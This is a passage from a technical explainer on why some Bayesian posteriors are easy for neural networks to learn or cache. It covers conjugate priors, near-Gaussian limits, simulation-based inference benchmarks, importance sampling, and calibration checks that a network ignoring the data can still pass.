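Language models can also predict hidden Markov models without being trained for the task. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 settings. Depending on the setting, the hidden state's dependence on its past was multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 0.99 at each step. The language models received only the observations, so they had to infer the probabilities from the sequence.

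Their accuracy reliably approached the theoretical optimum when forgetting was fast and the process was not too random. With slower forgetting (factors of 0.95 and 0.99), they needed much longer sequences, and in the hardest settings they fell short of the optimum. When forgetting was fast, a predictor that used the true probabilities but only the latest observation did almost as well as one that used the whole history.

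Dai and colleagues found a similar contrast in animal data. Given more than 1,000 earlier trials, a language model predicted the choices of mice with 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a model designed by neuroscientists. On a task where rats had to keep learning as the rewards drifted, longer histories barely helped the language model, and it did much worse than a specialised model.

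In some tasks, a model can never safely forget earlier steps. If a program swaps the values of its variables many times, missing one swap can make the final answer wrong. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Frontier models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well when each update simply gave a variable a new value. When updates depended on a variable's old value, such as adding 5 to it, the models did worse as sequences got longer. On the hardest problems, which involve copying and swapping values between variables, their accuracy fell almost to zero.

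All of these tasks are chains if you treat the full set of values as a single state, so low treewidth did not guarantee a good quick answer. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Hu and colleagues note that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size and precision can track every hidden Markov model accurately at all lengths, unless two classes of computation that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

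### Learning from local samples

In the cases so far, the training data included everything relevant to the query. In practice, a text usually covers a few closely related subjects, so a network may never see two distantly related facts together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) studies how this affects direct answers.

They generated probabilistic models with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links, and chose ten that had strong dependencies between variables that weren't directly linked. For each one, they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample showed only one neighbourhood, a central variable and others within a few links of it, with some left out at random. They also kept 25 pairs of variables in each model from appearing together in any sample.

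Direct answers were accurate for strongly related pairs that did appear together, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, or a typical error of about 6 percentage points. These answers typically differed from the base rates by about 34 points, so the transformer had learned more than how common each value was. The typical error was about 11 points when Prystawski and colleagues showed the transformer nearly all the variables in every sample, and about 23 points when they took the neighbourhoods from an unrelated model, so that variables seen together usually had little influence on each other.

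For the pairs that never appeared together, the transformer trained on correct neighbourhoods did significantly better if it generated values for intermediate variables first. Suppose A, B and C form a chain in which A matches B and B matches C, each with probability 0.9. Then A matches C with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network trained only on A with B and B with C can combine those two relationships to relate A to C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for an idealised predictor trained on neighbouring pairs in a chain, answers that go through the intermediate variables have less bias than direct ones.

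The intermediate steps had to be relevant, since random ones did not help. The transformer was about as accurate when it chose its own steps as when the researchers supplied the right ones. The variables it chose blocked every path of influence between the evidence and the target in 70 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent after training on the wrong neighbourhoods. Averaging over one or two sampled sequences of steps was less accurate than answering directly, and the benefit appeared only with more than three.

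Direct answers can become as accurate as step-by-step ones if the training data include the distant pairs. When Prystawski and colleagues showed the transformer all the variables and withheld nothing, direct answers eventually matched the step-by-step ones. This took about 650 million tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes), compared with about 200 million when the model trained on local samples and used intermediate steps.

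### How tangled are real networks?

Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 real networks. Finding the exact treewidth is itself intractable for large networks, so they calculated lower and upper limits. Some of their results were:

| Network | Nodes | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 to 18 |
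| Royal family tree | 3,007 | 11 to 24 |
| Yeast interactions | 2,284 | 54 to 255 |
| Paris roads | 4,325,486 | 55 to 521 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 142 to 247 |
| Wikipedia | 252,335 | 1,007 to 19,876 |

These are networks of roads, friendships and web links rather than probabilistic models, so they are only a rough guide. If each node were a yes-or-no variable that interacted with its neighbours, exact inference on the power grid would take at most about 2.6 billion multiplications, which is easy for a computer. For the Paris roads, the formula gives at least $7 \times 10^{16}$ multiplications per variable, and for Wikipedia exact inference would be infeasible.

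A network can have a high treewidth even when each node has few links. Maniu and colleagues also placed links at random among 10,000 nodes, and the treewidth stayed low only until the average node had slightly more than one link. Random links often join distant parts of a network and create long loops. Even purely local links can produce a high treewidth. A 30-by-30 grid has a treewidth of 30, although no node has more than four neighbours. A quick answer for a grid can still be accurate if influence fades with distance, because a small patch around the variable in question then contains almost all the relevant evidence.

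Many real networks have a dense core surrounded by tree-like parts. An algorithm can process the outer parts with little computation and leave only the core for more computationally demanding methods. In some of the infrastructure networks, the core was as small as 10 percent of the original network. For social networks and most of the others, continuing the process added so many links that the core became larger than the original, but stopping early, at a width of 5 to 10, often still reduced the size significantly.

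### When most links don't matter

Treewidth depends only on which variables share a table, so it can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose a clinic has 30 doctors, each of whom may be running late, and a patient has an appointment with one of them. The chance of a long wait could depend on which doctor the patient is seeing and on whether each of the 30 is late. A table covering every combination would have about 32 billion rows, and the treewidth is 31.

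But given the patient's doctor, the other 29 are irrelevant. The probability of a long wait is the average of its probability for each doctor, weighted by how likely the patient is to be seeing that doctor. This takes 30 terms, or one if the query names the doctor. Researchers call this context-specific independence, because which variables matter depends on the value of another variable. A network that learned to pick out the right doctor could give accurate answers despite the high treewidth.

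The difficulty can also change with the evidence. An unobserved symptom with no observed consequences drops out of the calculation, as the rash did in the first example. An observed fever can make the calculation harder, because it links all the diseases that might have caused it. Two queries to the same medical model can therefore have very different treewidths.

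## Why are conjugate and near-Gaussian posteriors easy to learn?

Sparse links reduce the number of variables that a calculation has to combine. Some formulas connecting the variables also help by letting a short summary replace a long list of data.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times to estimate $\theta$, its probability of heads. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of results. Let the prior be a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

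$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \theta^{a-1+h}\,(1-\theta)^{b-1+t}$$

This is another beta distribution, with $h$ added to $a$ and $t$ added to $b$. It doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, so the million sequences share 21 posteriors, one for each number of heads from 0 to 20. With $a = b = 1$, every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at first, and after 14 heads in 20 tosses the posterior mean is 15/22, or 68 percent.

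The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it determines the posterior as fully as the complete data do. The table therefore needs only 21 entries, one for each possible number of heads. Each entry is easy to calculate because the beta distribution is a conjugate prior for coin tosses, so the posterior is also a beta distribution. A prior with several peaks would still need only 21 entries, but each might require numerical integration. A network has to learn to count heads and compute a smooth function of the count. If the coin's bias drifted over time, the order of the tosses would matter and the count would no longer be enough.

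### Which models have short summaries?

Coin tosses belong to the exponential families, as do Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions. Their densities all have the form

$$p(x \mid \theta) = g(x)\,\exp\big(\eta(\theta) \cdot T(x) - A(\theta)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is a fixed list of features of the observation. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, the features are $x$ and $x^2$. Multiplying the densities of $n$ independent observations adds up their features, so $n$ and the sum of the $T(x_i)$ form a sufficient statistic. It is the same size for ten observations as for ten million. Each of these families also has a conjugate prior, and updating it only takes addition.

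Few other models have such a summary. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, applies to independent observations from a smooth density whose range of possible values does not depend on $\theta$. If a sufficient statistic varies continuously with the data and its dimension stays bounded as the data accumulate, the density must belong to an exponential family. Without the continuity condition, one could pack every observation into a single number by interleaving their digits.

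The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution is not an exponential family, and the exact posterior for its centre depends on the whole sorted list of observations. A uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$ is not an exponential family either, but the theorem does not apply to it because its range depends on $\theta$. The posterior for $\theta$ depends on the data only through the largest observation and the number of observations. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (Sun, Fang and Nicholls, 2026) used this model to test networks that summarise a dataset by averaging learned features of each observation. Averages suit exponential families but cannot represent a maximum, so Sun and colleagues supplied the maximum as an extra input.

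### One matrix multiplication

When everything is linear and Gaussian, most of the calculation can happen before the data arrive. Let the unknowns $\theta$ have a Gaussian prior with mean $m_0$ and covariance $P_0$. The measurements are $y = H\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $R$. The posterior is Gaussian, with covariance $P$ and mean $m$:

$$P = \big(P_0^{-1} + H^\top R^{-1} H\big)^{-1}, \qquad K = P H^\top R^{-1}, \qquad m = m_0 + K\,(y - H m_0)$$

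The data $y$ appear only in the last formula, so someone who knows how the measurements will work can calculate $P$ and $K$ beforehand. Each new dataset then requires only one matrix multiplication and some addition. Suppose a room's temperature has a prior mean of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and a thermometer has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then $K$ and $P$ are both 0.8. A reading of 25 gives a posterior mean of 24, and a reading of 18 gives 18.4. The posterior variance is 0.8 in both cases.

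With 100 unknowns and 1,000 measurements with independent noise, finding $P$ and $K$ takes roughly 20 million multiplications, while applying $K$ takes 100,000. A network with a single linear layer can represent the multiplication by $K$ exactly. Margossian and Blei derived a straight line because their model is linear and Gaussian too, although they also had to average over an unknown that all the observations share. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, applies the same update at every time step, and its matrices don't depend on the readings either.

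This only works if $H$ and $R$ are known in advance. If any of 40 sensors might fail, there are about a trillion possible sets of working sensors, and each needs its own $K$. Storing them all would be impractical, so a network that handled any set would have to learn something equivalent to inverting a matrix.

### Large samples and bell curves

Many models outside the exponential families have almost Gaussian posteriors once there are enough data. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem makes this precise. Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter value and $\hat\theta_n$ the value that makes $n$ independent observations most likely. Then

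$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(p(\theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),\; \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta_n,\; I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n\big)\Big) \to 0$$

in probability as $n$ grows. $I(\theta_0)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the true value. The prior does not appear in the limit, unlike in problems where it outweighs the data.

The theorem needs a correct model with a fixed number of parameters. The parameters must be identifiable, meaning that different values give different distributions of data. The true value must lie inside the allowed range, not on its edge, and the likelihood must be smooth. The prior must have a continuous, positive density near the true value.

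Under these conditions, a short approximate summary exists even when the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem rules out an exact one, as it does for the Cauchy distribution. A network only has to output the posterior's peak location, widths, and correlations, which comes to 65 numbers for ten parameters.

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian computed from the data at hand. It is centred on the posterior's peak, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior there. For 14 heads in 20 tosses and a uniform prior, the peak is at 0.7 and the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.10. Its total variation distance from the exact posterior is about 0.05. This error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 1,400 heads in 2,000 tosses it is about 0.005.

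More parameters make the approximation worse. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) proves a bound for finite samples that has essentially the form

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \delta_3 \, \frac{d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta_3$ depends on the third derivative of the log posterior near its peak. If $\delta_3$ were 1, then 10,000 observations would limit the error to 0.1 with ten parameters, but with 100 parameters the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. Keeping the bound fixed takes 100 times as much data for ten times as many parameters.

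*Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) explains that this rate is the best possible for a class of models that includes logistic regression, though other models can do better or worse. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) gives error bounds that are computable for finite samples, so users can get a guarantee for a particular dataset. How these bounds depend on dimension also varies by model.

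If the conditions fail, collecting more data may not help. Suppose each observation is $\theta^2$ plus noise. Since $\theta$ and $-\theta$ give the same distribution of data, the posterior keeps two peaks however many observations there are. Sun and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 20 observations from this model and tested them on 100. The networks restricted to a Gaussian had KL divergences of 2.3 to 5.7 nats from the true posterior. A flexible network that learned its own location and scale had a divergence of 0.14 nats. But a flexible network designed for a posterior that shrinks around a single centre had a divergence of 23 nats, so exploiting near-Gaussian structure can cause large errors when the structure is absent.

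### How much the shape of the posterior matters

Many scientific models can simulate data for any parameter values, but nobody can calculate their likelihoods. Simulation-based inference estimates posteriors from the simulated data, often by training a neural network. In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks where the likelihood is available, so they could compare each method's answers with a reference posterior.

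Their preferred score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell samples of the estimated posterior from samples of the reference. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can only guess, and 1 means it is always right. The best possible classifier would have an accuracy of $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A score of 0.55 therefore suggests a TV of about 0.1, or more if the classifier missed some differences.

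In 2021, Lueckmann and colleagues found that no method solved the hardest tasks with up to 100,000 simulations. They also compared methods that spread their simulations over the whole prior with sequential methods, which concentrate them on one observation. The sequential methods did only slightly better on the linear Gaussian tasks, where the posterior was Gaussian, but much better on most others.

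Networks have improved a lot since then. Amerio (2026), in *GenSBI*, compares an older type of network with newer ones after 30,000 simulations. The last column shows one of the newer models, a transformer trained with a method called score matching:

| Task | Posterior | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian linear | 10 parameters, Gaussian | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | 2 parameters, two Gaussians with one centre | 0.56 | 0.50 |
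| Two moons | 2 parameters, two crescents | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Bernoulli GLM | 10 parameters, one peak | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SLCP | 5 parameters, four peaks with sharp edges | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The older network was most accurate on the Gaussian posterior and least accurate on the one with four peaks, but the number of peaks doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The Bernoulli GLM, a regression model for yes-or-no data, has a posterior with only one peak, according to *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (2022). Both networks did worse on it than on the two crescents. Dimension may be part of the reason, because small errors in each parameter add up. Missing the centre of a Gaussian by 0.2 standard deviations gives a total variation distance of 0.08 with one parameter, and 0.25 with the same error in each of ten independent parameters.

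For the newer network, a complicated shape mostly increases the amount of training needed. It scored 0.51 on the Gaussian task after 10,000 simulations. On the task with four peaks, it scored 0.66 after 10,000 and 0.53 after 100,000. However, its answers are not strictly cached, because it produces samples by solving a differential equation, which requires running the network several times per query. The older network needs only one pass.

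### Finding the peak

A posterior with a simple shape can still be hard to locate. Encryption is an extreme example. Given a long enough message and its encrypted version, usually only one key fits, so the posterior over keys puts all its probability on a single point. With a good cipher, nobody can find that point in a reasonable time.

Networks can approximate the posterior poorly even on the conjugate Gaussian task. Sun and colleagues used a version with ten unknown means and $n$ observations of each. The correct posterior mean is the sample mean times $n/(n+1)$, and the variance is $0.1/(n+1)$. They gave their networks the sample mean as an input and trained them on 5 to 20 observations. With a Gaussian output, the classifier score worsened from 0.61 at 20 observations to 0.89 at 100.

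The network had learned a function that roughly fitted the training range rather than the formula itself. Its distributions were 9 percent too wide at 20 observations and 41 percent too wide at 100. The error in the mean grew from 0.11 to 0.59 posterior standard deviations, partly because the correct posterior gets narrower, so the same absolute error is more standard deviations. More careful training improved the score at 20 observations to 0.54. But at 100 observations, the regions that should have contained the true parameters 95 percent of the time did so only 39 percent of the time.

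Sun and colleagues fixed most of this by building theoretical predictions into their method. It starts from a statistical estimate of the posterior's centre and scales the width by $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the network only has to learn corrections. On the conjugate task, the scores fell to 0.51 and 0.57.

They also tested two scientific models, one of an epidemic and one of predators and prey. The posteriors for both are Gaussian to high accuracy. The table shows the scores of networks with flexible outputs:

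| Task | Learned centre and scale, 20 observations | Learned centre and scale, 100 observations | Supplied centre and scale, 20 observations | Supplied centre and scale, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate Gaussian | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Epidemic | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Predators and prey | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

All three posteriors have nearly the same shape, but the scores at 20 observations, within the training range, run from 0.58 to 0.98. The difference must come largely from the function that turns the data into a location and width. This function is close to a straight line in the conjugate task but much more complicated in the predator-prey model, where small changes in birth and death rates shift the timing of population cycles. With more training, the score on the predator-prey task only improved to 0.95.

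Supplying the centre helped, but finding it took computation for each query. For the predator-prey model, Sun and colleagues searched a grid of 28,561 parameter combinations and then refined the eight best, because a search from a single starting point can get stuck where the predicted cycles are out of step with the data. They call their method only partially amortized because it needs this computation for each query.

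### Predicting the next observation

Some queries don't require the location of the peak. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) predicts new observations instead of parameters. During training, a program repeatedly draws a process from a prior and generates a small dataset from it. The network receives some of the examples with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Its target is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

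$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

For the coin, this is the probability that the next toss comes up heads. A PFN trained on simulated coins with a uniform prior should learn to answer 15/22 after 14 heads in 20 tosses.

Averaging over a complicated posterior can give a simple predictive distribution. If each observation is $\theta^2$ plus noise and the observations so far average 1, the posterior for $\theta$ has peaks near 1 and −1. Values of $\theta$ near either peak make the next observation likely to be close to 1. The predictive distribution is therefore almost a single bell curve, and a network can learn it without representing the two peaks.

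The best-known PFN is TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers trained it on about 130 million synthetic datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). The datasets come from random causal models and include nonlinear relationships and uneven noise. A user supplies a whole table as input, and the weights stay fixed. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that TabPFN answers in a single pass, within milliseconds.

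Newer versions of TabPFN can handle larger tables. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) reports that the developers tested the first version, from 2022, only on classification with at most ten classes, using tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. They tested the second generation on up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and it can also predict continuous quantities. The latest releases, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, came out in 2026. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies both to chemical compounds and notes that they output a full distribution for each prediction. It also states that TabPFN has outperformed the previous best methods on a wide variety of tables.

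Nobody can calculate the exact posterior under such a complicated prior, so good predictions on real tables do not prove that the outputs are close to it. Even a perfect match would be correct only for the synthetic prior, which may not suit a particular table. Large tables are also a problem because standard attention compares every row with every other. Ten times as many rows take about 100 times as much computation.

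### Mixture models

In a mixture model, each data point comes from one of several processes, but we don't know which. With 200 points and three processes, there are $3^{200}$, or about $10^{95}$, ways to assign points to processes. Mixtures generally have no sufficient statistic of fixed size. If the processes have the same form, the posterior also has identical copies of each peak, because swapping the labels of two processes leaves it unchanged.

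In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, Kucharský and Bürkner (2025) trained networks for mixture models. They removed the duplicate peaks by requiring the processes' means to be in increasing order. One network compresses the dataset into a fixed-length summary, a second turns the summary into a posterior for the parameters, and a third estimates which process produced each point.

This worked well on simulated data. The classifier score against Markov chain Monte Carlo was 0.53 for one dataset from a mixture of three Gaussians and 0.56 for one from a two-state hidden Markov model. So a learned summary can be almost sufficient even when no exactly sufficient summary of fixed size exists. The network drew samples for 500 datasets in about 12 seconds, while Markov chain Monte Carlo took about 3 seconds per dataset.

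The results on real data were much less consistent. Kucharský and Bürkner used data from an experiment in which 11 people made quick decisions under changing rewards for speed and accuracy. Their model assumes that people switch between guessing and careful responding. Five of the 11 datasets had scores below 0.6, but two had scores of 0.98 and 0.99, where the network's posterior was too far off for importance sampling to correct.

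At least for the worst dataset, the main cause was probably the scarcity of similar cases in training rather than the mixture structure. That participant's posterior lay in the tails of the prior for two parameters, and the network substantially underestimated both. Its estimates of when the participant was guessing were still almost identical to the sampler's, because the two states were far enough apart that the parameter errors made little difference.

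## When is the prior alone a good enough answer?

If the data carry little information, the posterior can stay so close to the prior that one stored answer works for every dataset. Suppose someone is confident that a coin is nearly fair and uses a Beta(50, 50) prior for $\theta$, its probability of heads. After five tosses with $h$ heads, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{50 + h}{105}$$

Suppose a coin's probability of heads has a Beta(50, 50) prior, and we see $h$ heads in five tosses. The posterior mean, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss, is $(50+h)/105$. It runs from 0.476 after no heads to 0.524 after five, so always answering 0.5 is off by at most 0.024. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is $(1+h)/7$, which runs from 1/7 to 6/7, so an answer of 0.5 can be off by 0.36.

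A practical measure of this difference is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations the prior is worth. For a beta prior it is $a + b$, so the two priors are worth 100 and 2 tosses. With an effective sample size of $m$ and $n$ real observations, the prior mean has a weight of $m/(m+n)$ in the posterior mean. After five tosses, that weight is 95 percent for the first prior and 29 percent for the second. After 1,000 tosses, it is only 9 percent even for the Beta(50, 50) prior.

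A prior with a large effective sample size can still be wrong. If the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, 0.5 is close to the posterior after five tosses, but both are far from the true rate.

### A limit on the average error

The same idea works for models without an effective sample size. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how far one dataset $x$ moves the answer. Averaging over datasets, and replacing $p(\theta \mid x)$ with $p(x, \theta)/p(x)$, gives

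$$\sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = \sum_{x,\theta} p(x,\theta) \log \frac{p(x,\theta)}{p(x)\,p(\theta)} = I(\theta; x)$$

The result is the mutual information between the unknowns and the data. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance for each dataset to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so

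$$\text{average TV between prior and posterior} \le \sqrt{I(\theta; x)/2}$$

with $I$ in nats. For five tosses, the numbers are:

| | Beta(50, 50) prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.024 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Limit on the average TV | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Actual average TV | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Average error for the next toss | 0.009 | 0.21 |

The last row is smaller because it concerns only the probability of heads on the next toss. The data can noticeably change the distribution of $\theta$ while hardly changing that probability.

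For a Gaussian mean with $n$ observations, the mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + n/m)$, where $m$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The prior carries as much information as $m$ observations, so guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.1 in this way requires $m$ to be at least about $25n$.

### Correcting the prior with samples

When the posterior is close to the prior, correcting the prior at query time also takes little computation. Importance sampling can do this by weighting draws from the prior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.

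Let $L$ be that divergence, and let $\rho$ be a hypothesis's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. With $e^{L+t}$ draws, the average error in the estimated probability of any event is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log \rho > L + t/2)}$$

where $P$ is the probability under the posterior. With only $e^{L-t}$ draws, the average weight usually comes out far below its correct value of 1, because the sample misses the hypotheses that matter most. Both results need $\log \rho$ to stay close to its average, which Chatterjee and Diaconis say is fairly common in large systems. They also prove a similar theorem for the usual case in Bayesian inference, where one knows the weights only relative to each other.

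The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Suppose ten unknowns each have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, and an instrument measures each one with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average divergence is 23 nats, which corresponds to about ten billion draws. If the noise is 10 instead, the divergence is only 0.05 nats, and the prior needs almost no correction.

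The rule gives only an order of magnitude. Reducing the first term of the bound to 0.1 takes $10{,}000\,e^L$ draws, although Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) compares their approach with the older one, which uses the variance of the weights. A few very large weights can make the variance infinite while the KL divergence stays finite, because taking logarithms reduces their influence.

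The theorem applies to any starting distribution, so a network's cached answer can replace the prior. If the posterior's divergence from the cached answer is 2 nats instead of 23, the exponential of the divergence falls from about ten billion to about 7.

### A test for a rare disease

The prior can have a small average error but a large error on the queries that matter, as with the clinic software that always answered 1 percent. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test detects 99 percent of cases and is negative for 99.9 percent of healthy people. Out of a million people, 99 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do about 1,000 healthy people. The probability of disease after a positive test is therefore 99/1,099, or about 9 percent, which is about 900 times the prior.

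Software that ignored the test and always gave a probability of 0.01 percent would be off by about 0.02 percentage points on average. The error would be only 0.01 points for the 99.9 percent of people who test negative, but 9 points for the rest. A doctor who referred everyone with a probability of disease above 1 percent would refer no one using the software's answers, but would refer 1,099 people using correct posteriors, including 99 of the 100 who have the disease.

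The mutual information between the test result and the disease is only 0.0007 nats. Even a perfect test could not raise it above 0.001 nats, because there is so little uncertainty about a rare disease before the test. Low mutual information therefore shows that the prior is accurate on average, but not that the evidence is useless.

This also affects training. If a network always returns the prior, its average cross-entropy loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the mutual information, so learning to use the test would reduce the loss by only 0.0007 nats per patient. Choosing training cases so that half have positive tests raises this improvement to about 0.03 nats, nearly 50 times as much, without changing the correct answer for either test result.

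Rare events also break the simple rule for importance sampling. After a positive test, the posterior's divergence from the prior is 0.53 nats, and the exponential of that is 1.7, so by the rule about two draws from the prior should be enough. But two draws would almost certainly both be healthy people. The rule fails because $\log \rho$ is not close to its average; it is 6.8 for disease and −0.09 for no disease. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the rule in the original abstract leaves out these fluctuations, and that the full theorems are more precise.

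Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating an event's probability to within a small percentage of its true value. It replaces the posterior with the posterior given that the event happened. In this example, that distribution puts all its probability on disease. Its divergence from the prior is $\log 10{,}000$, so the rule gives 10,000 draws, about enough to expect one person with the disease.

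### Why calibration checks can miss the problem

Predictions are calibrated if about 10 percent of the cases given a probability of 10 percent turn out to be true. The software that ignores the test is perfectly calibrated because it gives everyone a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 of them has the disease.

Common checks on inference networks have the same weakness. Simulation-based calibration checking draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and uses the network to draw posterior samples given the data. It then ranks the true value among the samples. If the network is correct, every rank is equally likely over many repetitions. But every rank is also equally likely if the network always returns the prior, because then the true value and the samples all come from the same distribution.

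Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, proved more generally that if a network ignores any part of the data but handles the rest correctly, it passes every check that doesn't use the ignored part. Such a network might round every measurement to a whole number or leave out some observations.

Coverage checks have a similar problem. A region to which the network assigns 90 percent probability should contain the true value in 90 percent of simulations. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, proved that the prior passes this test if each region is the smallest one with the required probability. The prior gives the same region every time, and 90 percent of the true values fall inside it because they are also drawn from the prior.

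In one demonstration, a parameter had a standard Gaussian prior and was measured 50 times with noise of 0.1. The correct posterior was about 70 times narrower than the prior, but the prior still had the correct coverage in 500 simulations.

Lemos and colleagues developed a test that can detect the error. It picks a reference point and calculates what fraction of the network's samples are closer to that point than the true value is. For a correct posterior, all fractions between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The prior also passes if the reference points are chosen without looking at the data, but it fails if they depend on the data, for example if each one is the first measurement plus a random number. The true value tends to be near the measurements and most draws from the prior are not, so the fractions are no longer evenly spread.

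The choice of region also matters for newer methods. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score that is about 0.667 for a correct posterior and has a minimum of 0.5. On a similar problem, a network that returned the prior scored 0.6665, which is indistinguishable from a correct posterior's score. Centring the regions near the data lowered the network's score to 0.54.

Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood, when it is available, as well as the parameters. The true parameter value usually fits the data better than random draws from the prior, so its likelihood ranks too high. In their example with two unknown means and three observations, a handful of simulations was enough for this check to detect a posterior equal to the prior. The parameter ranks showed no problem.

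Smaller omissions were harder to detect. When the posterior ignored one observation out of three, detecting the error reliably took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one out of 20, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the error relatively quickly, but a user would have to know which observation to check.

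Splitting the simulations into groups by their data can also work. In the example with three observations, the ranks were far from uniform both when the average observation was high and when it was low, but the two errors cancelled out when the groups were combined. Modrák and colleagues warn that each group contains fewer simulations, and that testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms.

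A simpler check is to plot the network's estimates against the true values in simulated data. If the network always returns the prior, the estimates are all the same. For this reason, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) use this check alongside calibration in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*. The software package described in *BayesFlow 2* (2026) includes it by default, along with a plot of posterior contraction, which measures how much narrower the posterior is than the prior.

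Low contraction is sometimes correct. With the Beta(50, 50) prior, five tosses should reduce the variance by only about 5 percent. Without some idea of the correct posterior, one cannot tell whether a network is ignoring the data or the data contain little information.

*Posterior SBC* (2025) addresses a different limitation of the standard check, which averages over every dataset the prior could produce. The new check tests calibration for the observed data by drawing parameters from the estimated posterior and simulating further data from them. A network that always returned the prior would pass this check too if the ranks used only the parameters, because its first answer and its updated answer would be the same distribution.

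### How practice affects the weight on the prior

A network with limited capacity may use the prior but give it the wrong weight. In the earlier room-temperature example, the prior had a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The correct weight for a good thermometer's reading was 0.8, so a reading of 25 gave an estimate of 24. With a poor thermometer, whose noise is 4 degrees instead of 1, the correct weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 21.

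Now suppose a learner can only apply one weight to all readings. The weight that minimises its average squared error is

$$w = \frac{4}{4 + \text{average noise variance}}$$

The average is over the readings it practised on, so the best weight depends on how often it used each thermometer:

| Practice | Weight on the reading | Estimate after a reading of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% good thermometer | 0.62 | 23.1 |
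| 90% poor thermometer | 0.22 | 21.1 |

A learner that has practised mostly with the good thermometer overreacts to the poor one, while a learner that has practised mostly with the poor thermometer relies too much on the prior when it uses the good one. Both do as well as they can on average, given their limits. Telling them which thermometer they are using would not help if they could only add up their inputs, because the correct answer multiplies the reading by a weight that depends on the thermometer. A network with enough hidden units could learn this.

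*A theory of learning to infer*, by Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), uses this idea to explain why people sometimes neglect prior information and sometimes neglect evidence. According to the theory, people learn to approximate Bayesian inference with limited resources, and the queries they practise on determine which of the two they neglect. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that Dasgupta and colleagues represented the resource limit by reducing the number of hidden units in a trained inference network.

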